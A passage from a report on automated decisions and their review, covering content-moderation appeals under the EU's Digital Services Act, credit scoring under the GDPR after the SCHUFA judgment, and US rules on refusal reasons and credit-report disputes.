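The 45 million excludes complaints to Google Search, because Google gave no outcomes for them. The overall reversal rate for the half-year is also higher than the longer-term rate. The European Commission said in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA took effect.

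The platforms report these numbers themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the reports of all eight platforms they studied. TikTok, for example, reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but entered only 169.2 million in the public database. The researchers could not tell from the data which figure was more accurate.

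### Outside dispute bodies and default decisions

A user who loses the internal complaint can go to court or to a certified dispute body under Article 21. Very few choose a dispute body. Platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they had decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 6,641 (85.5%) went against the platform. In the first half of the year, users won only 52% of the disputes these bodies concluded, according to heise online.

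An outside body may find for the user simply because the platform sent it nothing to examine. Maynard suggests two other explanations, both plausible: stronger cases may survive to this stage, or platforms may be too lenient with themselves when they review their own decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and accepted over 12,000 as eligible. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* reports that the centre issued more than 7,000 default decisions, which are procedural rulings for the user made because the platform had not supplied the content or other evidence. By comparison, the centre found the platform's decision wrong in more than 1,700 cases, according to Glismann (2026), *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*.

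When the centre could examine a removed post, it overturned the removal 52% of the time. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples to comply with Meta's rules. The centre recommended restoring the picture with an age restriction, and Meta put it back. In more than 1,400 disputes about hate speech that platforms had refused to remove, the centre disagreed with the platform 70% of the time, ranging from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

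Default decisions could account for most of the gap between 52% and 85.5%. If users win every default and 52% of the cases that somebody examines, defaults would need to make up about 70% of all decisions to bring the overall rate to 85.5%. Confirming this would require platform totals that separate defaults from other losses, but a share that large is plausible, since one dispute body issued 7,000 defaults in a year.

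A default decision shows that the platform failed to support its action when an independent body asked it to. Like the default judgment against Uber in 2021, it shows little about whether the platform was right. Platforms failed to provide this support most often for suspended accounts. More than 14,000 people asked the centre to review a suspension or restriction, and over 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but by the end of March 2026 the centre had received enough evidence to assess fewer than 150 account suspensions fully. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, said that platforms often blamed "operational limitations".

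A user who wins by default may still not get the account back, because platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith but are not bound by their rulings. Griffin and Stallman argue that account removals deserve the most thorough human review, but these are the cases in which the outside body has had the least information.

### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or 46.2% of those that people challenged. It received about six complaints for every hundred actions it reported taking on its own initiative. Its overall error rate can't be worked out from the complaint figures, because they don't show how many of the unchallenged actions were wrong. Assuming each reversal corrected a mistake, the rate would be just under 3% if all the unchallenged actions were right, and 46% if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones.

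People have many reasons not to complain. Some know they broke the rules, and others no longer care about the post by the time it disappears. Users also cannot contest a restriction they never hear about, and Mekić discovered X's restriction only because other people mentioned it. Platforms can also discourage complaints. Maynard found that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in the second half of 2025 for repeatedly filing manifestly unfounded complaints. These suspensions may have stopped a lot of spam, but they could also have put off some users with a good case.

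A platform can reverse a decision that was correct when it was made. Suppose a marketplace removes a toy listing because the seller has not supplied a safety certificate. The seller complains, attaches the certificate and gets the listing back. This would count as a reversal, although the software applied the rule correctly to the information it had. Such cases may partly explain why SHEIN and Google Shopping reverse over 90% of contested decisions.

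A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its first decisions are good, that many people complain without grounds, or that its reviewers rarely look hard enough to find a mistake. A high rate does not prove that people are doing the reviewing, because a second program with a more lenient threshold could reverse millions of decisions without anybody reading a complaint. The rate is therefore poor evidence of compliance with Article 20(6).

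The accuracy figures that platforms publish do not solve the problem. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, which should mean that about 2.4% of the items it flagged broke no rule. That rate would give 6.2 million mistakes across all 258.7 million actions, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions TikTok reversed after complaints. The two figures may cover somewhat different decisions, since people can also complain when a platform leaves a reported post up. But at least one of them must be a poor measure of how often TikTok wrongly removes content.

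To estimate the real error rate, independent reviewers would need a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones, and enough context to judge them. Griffin and Stallman propose supervising the software by regularly checking representative samples. Such checks could measure its mistakes far better than complaints do, but users whose cases fell outside the sample would still need a person to read their complaints.

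## Credit scoring in the EU: the SCHUFA ruling and after

A borrower who is refused a loan often has to deal with two companies, one that calculated the score and one that turned down the loan, and each can say that the other is responsible. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR before.

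### Two companies and one refusal

SCHUFA gives banks and other businesses a score for how likely someone is to pay. It places the person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group did. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

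In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22 in order. The first is that there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the term, but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the judges thought the concept broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The second condition, that the decision rests solely on automated processing, was met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The third, a legal or similarly significant effect, depended on what banks did with the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost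 all cases. The CJEU concluded that where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, the calculation is itself the decision.

Under this reasoning, the decision is the score itself. No human took part in it, so the second condition, that the decision is solely automated, is met whatever the bank's employee does. In the Uber cases, the work of the staff in Krakow was relevant to that condition. The bank employee's role matters only to the third condition, because a score that the bank hardly uses does not affect the borrower much. An underwriter could have all the authority, training and paperwork that the Article 29 Working Party recommends, and SCHUFA's score could still be an automated decision if the underwriter draws strongly on it.

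The CJEU chose this reading to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally does not have the information. And a bureau could always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

The judgment also settled two older arguments. It confirmed the Article 29 Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, and it held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights that Article 22 requires for decisions based on contract or consent, including human intervention. This second point may matter most to benefits claimants, and the reasoning about scores could also apply to the risk scores that welfare offices use to choose whom to investigate.

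It is less clear what human intervention at a credit bureau would achieve. A SCHUFA employee can correct a record and recalculate the score, but only the bank can approve the loan, and its staff may not know why the score is low.

### How much reliance is too much

The test in the judgment is whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The CJEU set no percentage and did not need one, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which is close to total reliance. Most lenders' practice is probably harder to classify.

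Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 600. Its underwriters may be confirming the refusals without reading the files. Or they may read every file and find that most people with low scores have low incomes and a lot of debt, which a decent score should reflect. The refusal rate is the same either way. A more useful test is to look at applicants whose score conflicts with the rest of their file, such as someone who scores 580 but whose income has just doubled. If the bank refuses nearly all of these people too, the underwriters' reading makes little difference.

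A bank may also rely on the score only to refuse applications. It rejects applicants with low scores automatically, while staff carefully check the payslips and existing loans of those with high scores. The bank could truthfully say that people examine most of the loans it grants, but the applicants it refuses get no such review, and the CJEU relied on a finding about refusals.

Another difficulty is that a bureau's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score can fall under Article 22 when it goes to a bank that follows it but not when it goes to one that barely looks at it, and the bureau may not know how each bank uses it. CRIF, a credit bureau with an office in Vienna, has told its business customers that their obligations depend on whether they make significant use of a bureau's score or also apply other scores or decision rules, "including manual intervention".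 This is a fair summary of the law, but a company that wants fewer obligations could also use it as a guide to what to add, even if the result is only token review.

German courts have interpreted the judgment differently. According to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026), the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart held that generating a score is profiling but not automated decision-making, and is distinct from the decision on the contract. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) would not stop a bureau from scoring someone who had not shown concretely that a business had based a decision wholly or largely on the score. Few refused borrowers could show that, because the evidence is in the bank's files.

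On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made it much easier for borrowers to prove that a credit score was decisive. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the burden of proof stays with the borrower in principle. But the court now presumes that the score was decisive if the bureau sent it to a business and the business made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The bureau then has to cast doubt on that presumption. The judges relied on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, which is hard when three parties are involved and none of them has all the information.

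SCHUFA's side also argued that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The court answered that such a duty does not establish how much weight banks give the score in practice. The Amsterdam appeal court had treated Uber's written protocols in much the same way. But Uber employed the reviewers and could have produced records of their work, whereas SCHUFA will need the bank's help to do so. If the bank has kept no record of why its underwriter refused the loan, SCHUFA will probably lose even if the underwriter considered the application carefully.

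The presumption determines which side loses when evidence is missing. If a bank's records show that the underwriter considered the score along with several other factors, a court would still have to decide how much weight on the score is too much, and no court seems to have done so yet.

### Explaining a score

A person who does not know why their score is low has little to say to a human reviewer. The CJEU dealt with this problem in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another company that assesses creditworthiness. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment.

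The full judgment, CJEU (2025), interprets the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

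The bureau might tell the applicant with 580 points that without the recorded arrears the score would have been 640, above the bank's threshold of 600. If the arrears belong to somebody with the same name, the applicant now knows which entry to dispute and that winning the dispute would change the outcome. A general statement that payment history affects scores would not have told the applicant either of these things.

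Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This changes the argument SCHUFA had used against OQ since 2018. Her own case then went back to Wiesbaden.

She won there. The court held that SCHUFA had to describe individually how it had arrived at her score, and that abstract or general information was not enough, according to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce. The Hessian commissioner must take action against SCHUFA but can choose the means. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* dates the 137-page decision to 19 November 2025, while the chamber of commerce gives 19 December. OQ's score had been 85.96%. If that is a probability of repayment, about one in seven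 comparable borrowers would be expected to default. Seven years after her complaint, she had won a better explanation, but nobody had ordered a lender to look at her application again.

The Federal Court's rulings of October 2026 go into more detail about what a bureau must explain. SCHUFA had sent the claimant in the lead case a letter listing all the scores it had passed on over twelve months. For enquiries from a single bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. It rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to a minus sign. Pfitzer reports that the court considered this insufficient for an automated decision. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weights the types of data, and why the scores differ so much, but not how scientifically reliable the model is.

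The Federal Court set aside the judgment in the claimant's favour and sent his case back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, along with three others, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him. According to the Federal Court, a person is entitled to an explanation of the calculation only if a third party has largely relied on the score when deciding on a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculates one of the disputed scores, the "base score", only for the person's own information. If that is true, SCHUFA need not explain it.

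Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects strongly to the requirement of harm, because it lets people find out how the system works only after they have lost a loan or a flat through it. Metikoš had already argued for a wider reading of Article 15 after the Uber appeal, and the wording leaves room for one, since it requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22. The harm requirement is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to sort out a bad score before applying for a mortgage. They can ask for the stored data and spot a wrong entry, but they have no right to learn how much it affects the score.

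SCHUFA has been moving since spring 2026 to a new score with twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. Hubrig is sceptical of this claim too. If the published criteria are as clear as SCHUFA promises, the requirement of harm will matter less for SCHUFA's own scores, though other bureaus can still insist on it.

Lenders also have to explain their decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). The company's software had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit records, and the company did not properly explain the refusals when the customers asked. According to the authority's own statement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated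 and improved its process.

### An Austrian ban and a new German exception

The Austrian data protection authority has gone beyond explanations. A consumer who applied online for an electricity contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft did not get one because of a fully automated score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb complained on the consumer's behalf in August 2024. The decision, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), names both companies as respondents, so neither could refer the consumer to the other.

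According to noyb (2025), the authority found the scoring unlawful, reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and told them to explain their decisions. It also prohibited KSV1870 from carrying out such checks on the complainant without consent. Because the ban covers only the complainant, KSV1870 could, on this decision alone, continue to score everybody else in Austria in the same way, although others could now bring the same complaint with a good chance of success.

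Germany has taken the opposite route and made an exception for scoring. The Wiesbaden court had doubted whether the old German rule, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, could authorise SCHUFA's work, since it covered the use of scores but not their creation. A new section 37a replaced it on 20 November 2026. Six days later the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, set out its view of the change in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). Section 37a adds an exception to the prohibition in Article 22, as national law may do. It does not by itself make processing personal data lawful, so the bureau still needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

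If a bureau meets the conditions of section 37a, the prohibition no longer applies to its score, however heavily the bank relies on it. The score is still an automated decision, so the borrower keeps the right to an explanation. According to Pfitzer, that right does not depend on whether the decision was lawful. Under the 2023 judgment, the exception is valid only if German law gives the borrower a way to reach a human and contest the result.

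The authorities also want bureaus and lenders to consider the section's lists of criteria when they weigh interests under the general rules, whether or not the score leads to an automated decision. If the courts agree, a company will gain less from having a clerk sign off every refusal. The sign-off might take the decision outside Article 22, but the criteria would still influence which data the company may use.

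A credit check can break data protection law even when a person makes the final decision. A solar installer in Berlin ran SCHUFA checks on potential customers before first visiting their homes. On 28 May 2026 the city's administrative court upheld a warning from the regulator, because the company had no lawful basis for checking customers that early and had not updated its privacy notice when it changed the timing of the checks. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over SCHUFA checks run before site visits* describes the outdated notice as the decisive failure.

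### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, a newer EU law gives borrowers a right to human intervention that does not depend on how strongly the bank relied on the score. Article 18 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November 2026. The right, set out in Article 18(8), arises whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the main basis for the decision. A bank that has an underwriter read every file still owes its customers this right if a computer produced one of the figures in the file.

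Under Article 18, the consumer has to ask for human intervention, so the review happens after the decision. The duty falls on the lender, which can change the outcome, not on the credit bureau. The AI Act regulates credit-scoring systems mainly through duties on the companies that build and use them, whereas Article 18 gives the consumer a claim against the lender.

The first part of the right is a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The gap that worried the CJEU may reappear here, because a bank that bought its score from SCHUFA often does not know the logic behind it. The bank will have to get the explanation from SCHUFA by contract, or send the customer to SCHUFA and risk breaching its own duty to explain.

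Consumers may also give the creditor their own point of view. An applicant can point out, for example, that the arrears are somebody else's or that the income on file is out of date. This right is of little use without the explanation, because applicants would have to guess what to address.

Finally, the consumer can request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. Including the decision matters because a reviewer who only recalculated the score could leave the refusal in place. The directive does not specify how senior the reviewer must be, what the reviewer must read or how quickly the bank must reply, so a bank could formally comply by having the same underwriter look at the same screen again. The Platform Work Directive is stricter on these points, with requirements on competence and authority and a two-week deadline. Courts may fill the gaps in the credit directive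 from the GDPR, under which a reviewer must be able to change the decision, but they have not had time to do so yet.

The directive lets a bank lend only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations under the contract. A reviewer who overrides a refusal therefore needs more than sympathy for the applicant. The reason must bear on repayment, such as a corrected record or proof of higher income.

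When creditors reject an application, they must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment used automated processing, they must also disclose that, along with the consumer's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Member states have to write the directive into their own law. Germany's parliament passed its act on 17 April 2026 and used it to add the new scoring rules in section 37a, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The directive does not cover mortgages, and it generally covers loans only up to €100,000. Ordinary phone and electricity contracts are not credit agreements, so the woman whom the Austrian phone operator turned away and the consumer whose KSV1870 score kept them from getting an electricity contract would still have to rely on the GDPR.

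### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 matters a lot for those people. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may take them. The three grounds would stay the same, but a company could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have taken the decision.

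There is a reasonable case for this. A bank can nearly always hire an underwriter, so most lenders cannot use the contract exception if the Article 29 Working Party's necessity test is applied strictly. The SCHUFA judgment made the problem more pressing because it brought under Article 22 many scores that bureaus had believed were outside it. A lender without a usable exception can ask for consent, which applicants who need the money are unlikely to refuse, wait for a national law like section 37a, or pay someone to approve the software's refusals. Borrowers may well be better off with an openly automated decision and a right to human review afterwards than with a token review that leaves them no right under Article 22.

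The change from a right to a list of conditions may matter less than EDRi fears, because automated decisions outside the list would still be forbidden. The change to the contract ground is more serious. If automation can count as necessary even when a person could decide, it is hard to see when it would ever be unnecessary. The necessity requirement would then do little to restrict lenders, and borrowers would depend on review after the decision.

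The proposal could also help credit bureaus. SCHUFA has no contract with the borrower, but Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", and that controller need not be the company that calculated the score. A bureau might argue that its score is necessary for the bank's loan contract. At present it would have to explain why the bank could not have judged the application without an automated score, but the new wording would make that much less of an obstacle.

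If the talks with the Parliament keep the wording of the member states' April compromise, Article 22 will still be worded as a prohibition, but a phone company that refuses customers automatically will find the contract exception far easier to use. It would still have to offer a human review to any customer who asked. Banks would remain bound by the Consumer Credit Directive whichever version is adopted, because the right in its Article 18 does not depend on Article 22.

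## Credit in the United States: reasons and disputes instead of human review

An American lender may use software alone to refuse a loan, and federal law gives the applicant no right to request human intervention comparable to the one EU borrowers now have. Federal law relies instead on two older statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and, since a 1976 amendment, has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people dispute errors in their credit bureau files. A few states, including California and Colorado, have added their own rules on automated decisions.

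Neither federal duty depends on whether a person or software made the decision. A lender that uses software to refuse applications has the same duty to give reasons as one whose loan officer reads every file, and it can't avoid that duty by having a clerk confirm each refusal. American courts also don't have to decide whether a refusal was "solely automated", which was a major issue in the Uber and SCHUFA cases.

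### What the refusal letter must contain

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender would have to tell the applicant with 580 points what pulled the score down.

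The FCRA imposes further duties if the lender used a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. It must also disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that hurt the score, explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute it, and tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice came close to concluding that the bureau did make the decision.

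So an American borrower normally gets within weeks, without suing, some of what OQ spent seven years trying to get from SCHUFA. But the explanation gives little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and "length of residence" is a specific enough reason. Our applicant would read that late payments had lowered the score. The lender would not have to mention that the score would be 640 without them, which is the kind of information the EU judges recommended in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

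### Scoring and judgment

Regulation B divides lenders' methods into credit scoring systems and "judgmental systems". A credit scoring system must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". This means that the lender, or whoever built the system, compared borrowers who repaid with borrowers who did not, validated the result by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it from time to time. Every other method is a judgmental system.

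Under the regulation, a program that applies a manager's untested rules of thumb counts as "judgmental" even if no loan officer reads the file. The classification depends on whether anyone has checked the method against repayment data, whether or not a person makes the decision.

The distinction affects how a lender may use age. A validated scoring system may include age as a factor, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess something relevant to repayment, such as whether a borrower close to retirement will have enough income to repay the loan. American law here allows a tested formula more freedom than a person, which is roughly the reverse of Article 22.

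The reasons a lender must give also depend on whether a formula or a loan officer refused the applicant. If a formula did, the lender must choose from the factors it scored, even if the applicant wouldn't see how they relate to repayment. If a loan officer did, the reasons must come from what the officer looked at in the file. A lender that uses both must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. An underwriter who only confirms the software's refusal therefore can't replace its reasons with better-sounding ones.

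The commentary suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose our applicant is 45 points below that average on payment history and 20 below on length of credit history, but 20 above on debt and 20 above on income. The letter should give payment history first and length of credit history second.

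The main reasons for a refusal are easy to identify when a scorecard adds up points. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so a late payment might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one. Two defensible methods of dividing up the score can then produce different main reasons for the same refusal. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate, but it was written with scorecards in mind and does not specify which method is right.

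### Guidance on AI refusals in late 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, once held that a complex model did not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender could not use a model that prevented it from doing so. It took this position in Circular 2022-03, which covered creditors that use complex algorithms "in any aspect" of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the closest box on the government's sample form was not enough when the true reason was something else.

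The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, which also quotes the agency as saying that withdrawal "is not necessarily final". In *CFPB revokes guidance in sweeping rollback of agency policies and priorities* (2025), Morgan Lewis counted at least 33 guidance documents that remained in force, but the circular it highlights concerns credit card rewards.

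The withdrawal has a limited effect because the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. A lender that cannot tell why its model rejected an application still cannot write an accurate letter. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). But borrowers no longer have an agency that is committed to this reading of the law and might act on it.

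Bank regulators have not filled the gap with rules. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in Milan on 16 November 2026 that developers struggle to make AI models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Barr also wanted to reduce the risk of AI reinforcing biases in consumer lending. PYMNTS reports that the Fed has also warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending.

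A governor's speech does not bind banks, and not all of Barr's colleagues share this emphasis. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision of banks, said in July that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. Still, Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, describes the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, pressing lenders about their use of AI. These examinations are confidential, so a refused applicant is unlikely to learn the results.

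### How a dispute travels

The nearest American equivalent to a right of review is the right to dispute the data in a credit report. For example, an applicant whose report contains somebody else's late payments can dispute them with the credit bureau. Under the FCRA, the bureau must then carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge and normally within 30 days.

The applicant complains to the bureau online or by post, and may enclose a letter showing that the account belongs to another person with the same name. The bureau's staff or software then reduces the complaint to a short numerical code, such as the one for "not his/hers". The bureau can add about a line of free text, and since 2013 it has also been able to attach documents.

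The bureau must notify the furnisher, the company that supplied the entry, within five business days. Here the furnisher is the lender on the disputed account. The bureau notifies it through e-OSCAR, an electronic system that the large bureaus share. The message contains the code and the identifying details in the bureau's file. The furnisher must itself investigate and review all the relevant information it received. It then answers that the entry is correct, or tells the bureau to change or delete it.

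The bureau applies the answer and writes to the applicant. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify, so the industry bears the risk of missing records. If the entry stays, the applicant can add a short statement to the file or sue. If the bureau deletes the entry, the applicant's score will probably rise, but the refusal stands, and the FCRA does not require the lender to look at the application again.

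People may handle all of these steps without ever examining the disputed fact. The bureau's clerk chooses a code, the furnisher's clerk compares a name and address with a screen, and each relies on the other to check the fact itself. The CFPB reported in 2012 that the three big bureaus resolved only about 15% of disputed items themselves and passed the rest to furnishers.

### Courts on repeating the lender's answer

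The leading case is *Cushman v. Trans Union* (Third Circuit, 1997). Jennifer Cushman was a college student when someone, possibly a member of her household, obtained credit cards in her name and left about $2,400 unpaid. She told the credit bureau Trans Union that the cards were fraudulent. Its clerks asked the card issuers whether the personal details in her file matched those on the accounts. They matched, as they would if a thief had used her real details, and Trans Union kept the debts on her report. The clerks earned $7.50 an hour and were expected to complete ten investigations an hour.

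The trial judge ruled for Trans Union without letting the jury decide, but the appeals court reversed. It held that a reinvestigation must involve more than "merely parroting information received from other sources". Whether a bureau must go beyond the original source depends on whether the consumer has warned the bureau, or the bureau should know, that the source may be unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm a false entry could do. A jury could find that six minutes and a matching address were not enough to check the dispute.

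The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach to Uber in 2023. Both courts accepted that employees had handled the case and asked what those employees had contributed. The test in *Cushman* is more practical, though, because it defines when a reviewer must look further without requiring a full inquiry into every complaint.

Furnishers face a similar standard. In *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004), the bank claimed that Linda Johnson shared responsibility for her husband's credit card account, and she said she had only been an authorised user. MBNA's employees only checked her details against its computer records. The Fourth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $90,300, holding that a furnisher must make a reasonable inquiry, not just a superficial one.

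Courts have been more lenient with credit bureaus when the dispute is about law. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), borrowers argued that state lending laws made their loans void. The Seventh Circuit held that a credit bureau is not a court and need not decide whether a debt is legally valid. This is reasonable, since a clerk who processes disputes using codes can't rule on a contract. But a borrower whose debt is legally invalid may have to win a lawsuit against the lender before the bureau will correct the file.

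The line between fact and law is not always clear, and bureaus have an incentive to describe a dispute as legal. In a recent Illinois case, a woman's report showed a growing balance and a charge-off (a debt the lender has written off as a loss) even after her card issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused three bureaus' joint request to dismiss her claim. She still has to prove that their reinvestigation was unreasonable.

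### The suit against Experian

On 7 January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, one of the largest American credit bureaus, over what the agency's press release called "sham investigations". The central allegation, set out on the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, is that Experian routinely only sent disputes to furnishers and applied their answers, even when it had evidence that a particular furnisher was unreliable. *Cushman* requires a bureau to look further in a similar situation, but the CFPB alleges that this was Experian's general practice.

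The CFPB also alleges that Experian put deleted errors back on credit reports. When a lender sells a debt, the buyer may report it again, and Experian allegedly failed to match the new entry with the one it had removed. A consumer could win a dispute and find the same debt on the report months later.

Law360 reported that Experian asked the court to dismiss the case as late and overblown, calling it an "attempt to legislate through enforcement". The argument has some force if the CFPB wants a general duty to investigate independently, because the FCRA makes the furnisher part of the process and *Cushman* requires more only in some circumstances. It is weaker against the allegation that Experian knew which furnishers were unreliable.

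In May 2025 Judge Michelle Williams Court let much of the case go ahead. She found that the CFPB had sufficiently alleged, among other things, that Experian failed to send furnishers complete dispute records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). Most of the argument since then has been about time limits. In August she dismissed claims about violations between January 2018 and October 2021 because the CFPB had discovered the conduct more than three years before it sued. Orrick's *District court dismisses CFPB claims against credit reporting agency as time-barred* (2025) explains that an agreement to pause the time limit named only Experian's parent company. The CFPB amended its complaint to say that both sides had left the subsidiary out by mistake, and in October the judge allowed the claims to proceed.

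Experian filed its formal answer on 3 November 2025 with six affirmative defences. The CFPB challenged five of them, and in January 2026 the judge struck out the one that relied on the agency's delay in suing, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). In July 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court has yet decided whether Experian's investigations were shams.

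The CFPB filed the suit in the last two weeks of the Biden administration. In March 2025 the agency asked for a pause so that its new acting director could review the case, but the judge refused. In May the CFPB withdrew its circular on reasonable investigation of disputes and two older bulletins on furnishers' duties, but in August it filed a new complaint that depends on the same parts of the FCRA.

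### Correct data and an unfair model

The American approach works reasonably well in principle for an applicant whose credit report includes somebody else's arrears. The letter lists late payments as a reason, the report shows which account they came from, and the bureau has to delete the entry if nobody can verify it. A token reinvestigation can leave the error in place, but the applicant can sue over it and rely on almost thirty years of case law.

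It does much less for someone whose data are correct. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants who have had four employers in three years. A lender using it refuses a seasonal farm worker who has never missed a payment, and the letter accurately gives length of employment as the reason. The worker has nothing to dispute, because the employment record is correct. At most, the worker could respond to the reason by trying a different lender or changing careers.

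This problem becomes more common as lenders use more kinds of data. *Alternative Data* (2026), in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes benefits from records such as bank account cash flow, which can help "invisible primes", people with low scores and short credit histories who are nevertheless unlikely to default. It assesses data unrelated to an applicant's finances less favorably. The right to correct an error can also depend on where the lender got the data. If a lender buys a rental history from a reporting agency, the FCRA's dispute process applies. If it asks the landlord directly, the applicant can find out what kind of information the lender used but has no bureau to reinvestigate it.

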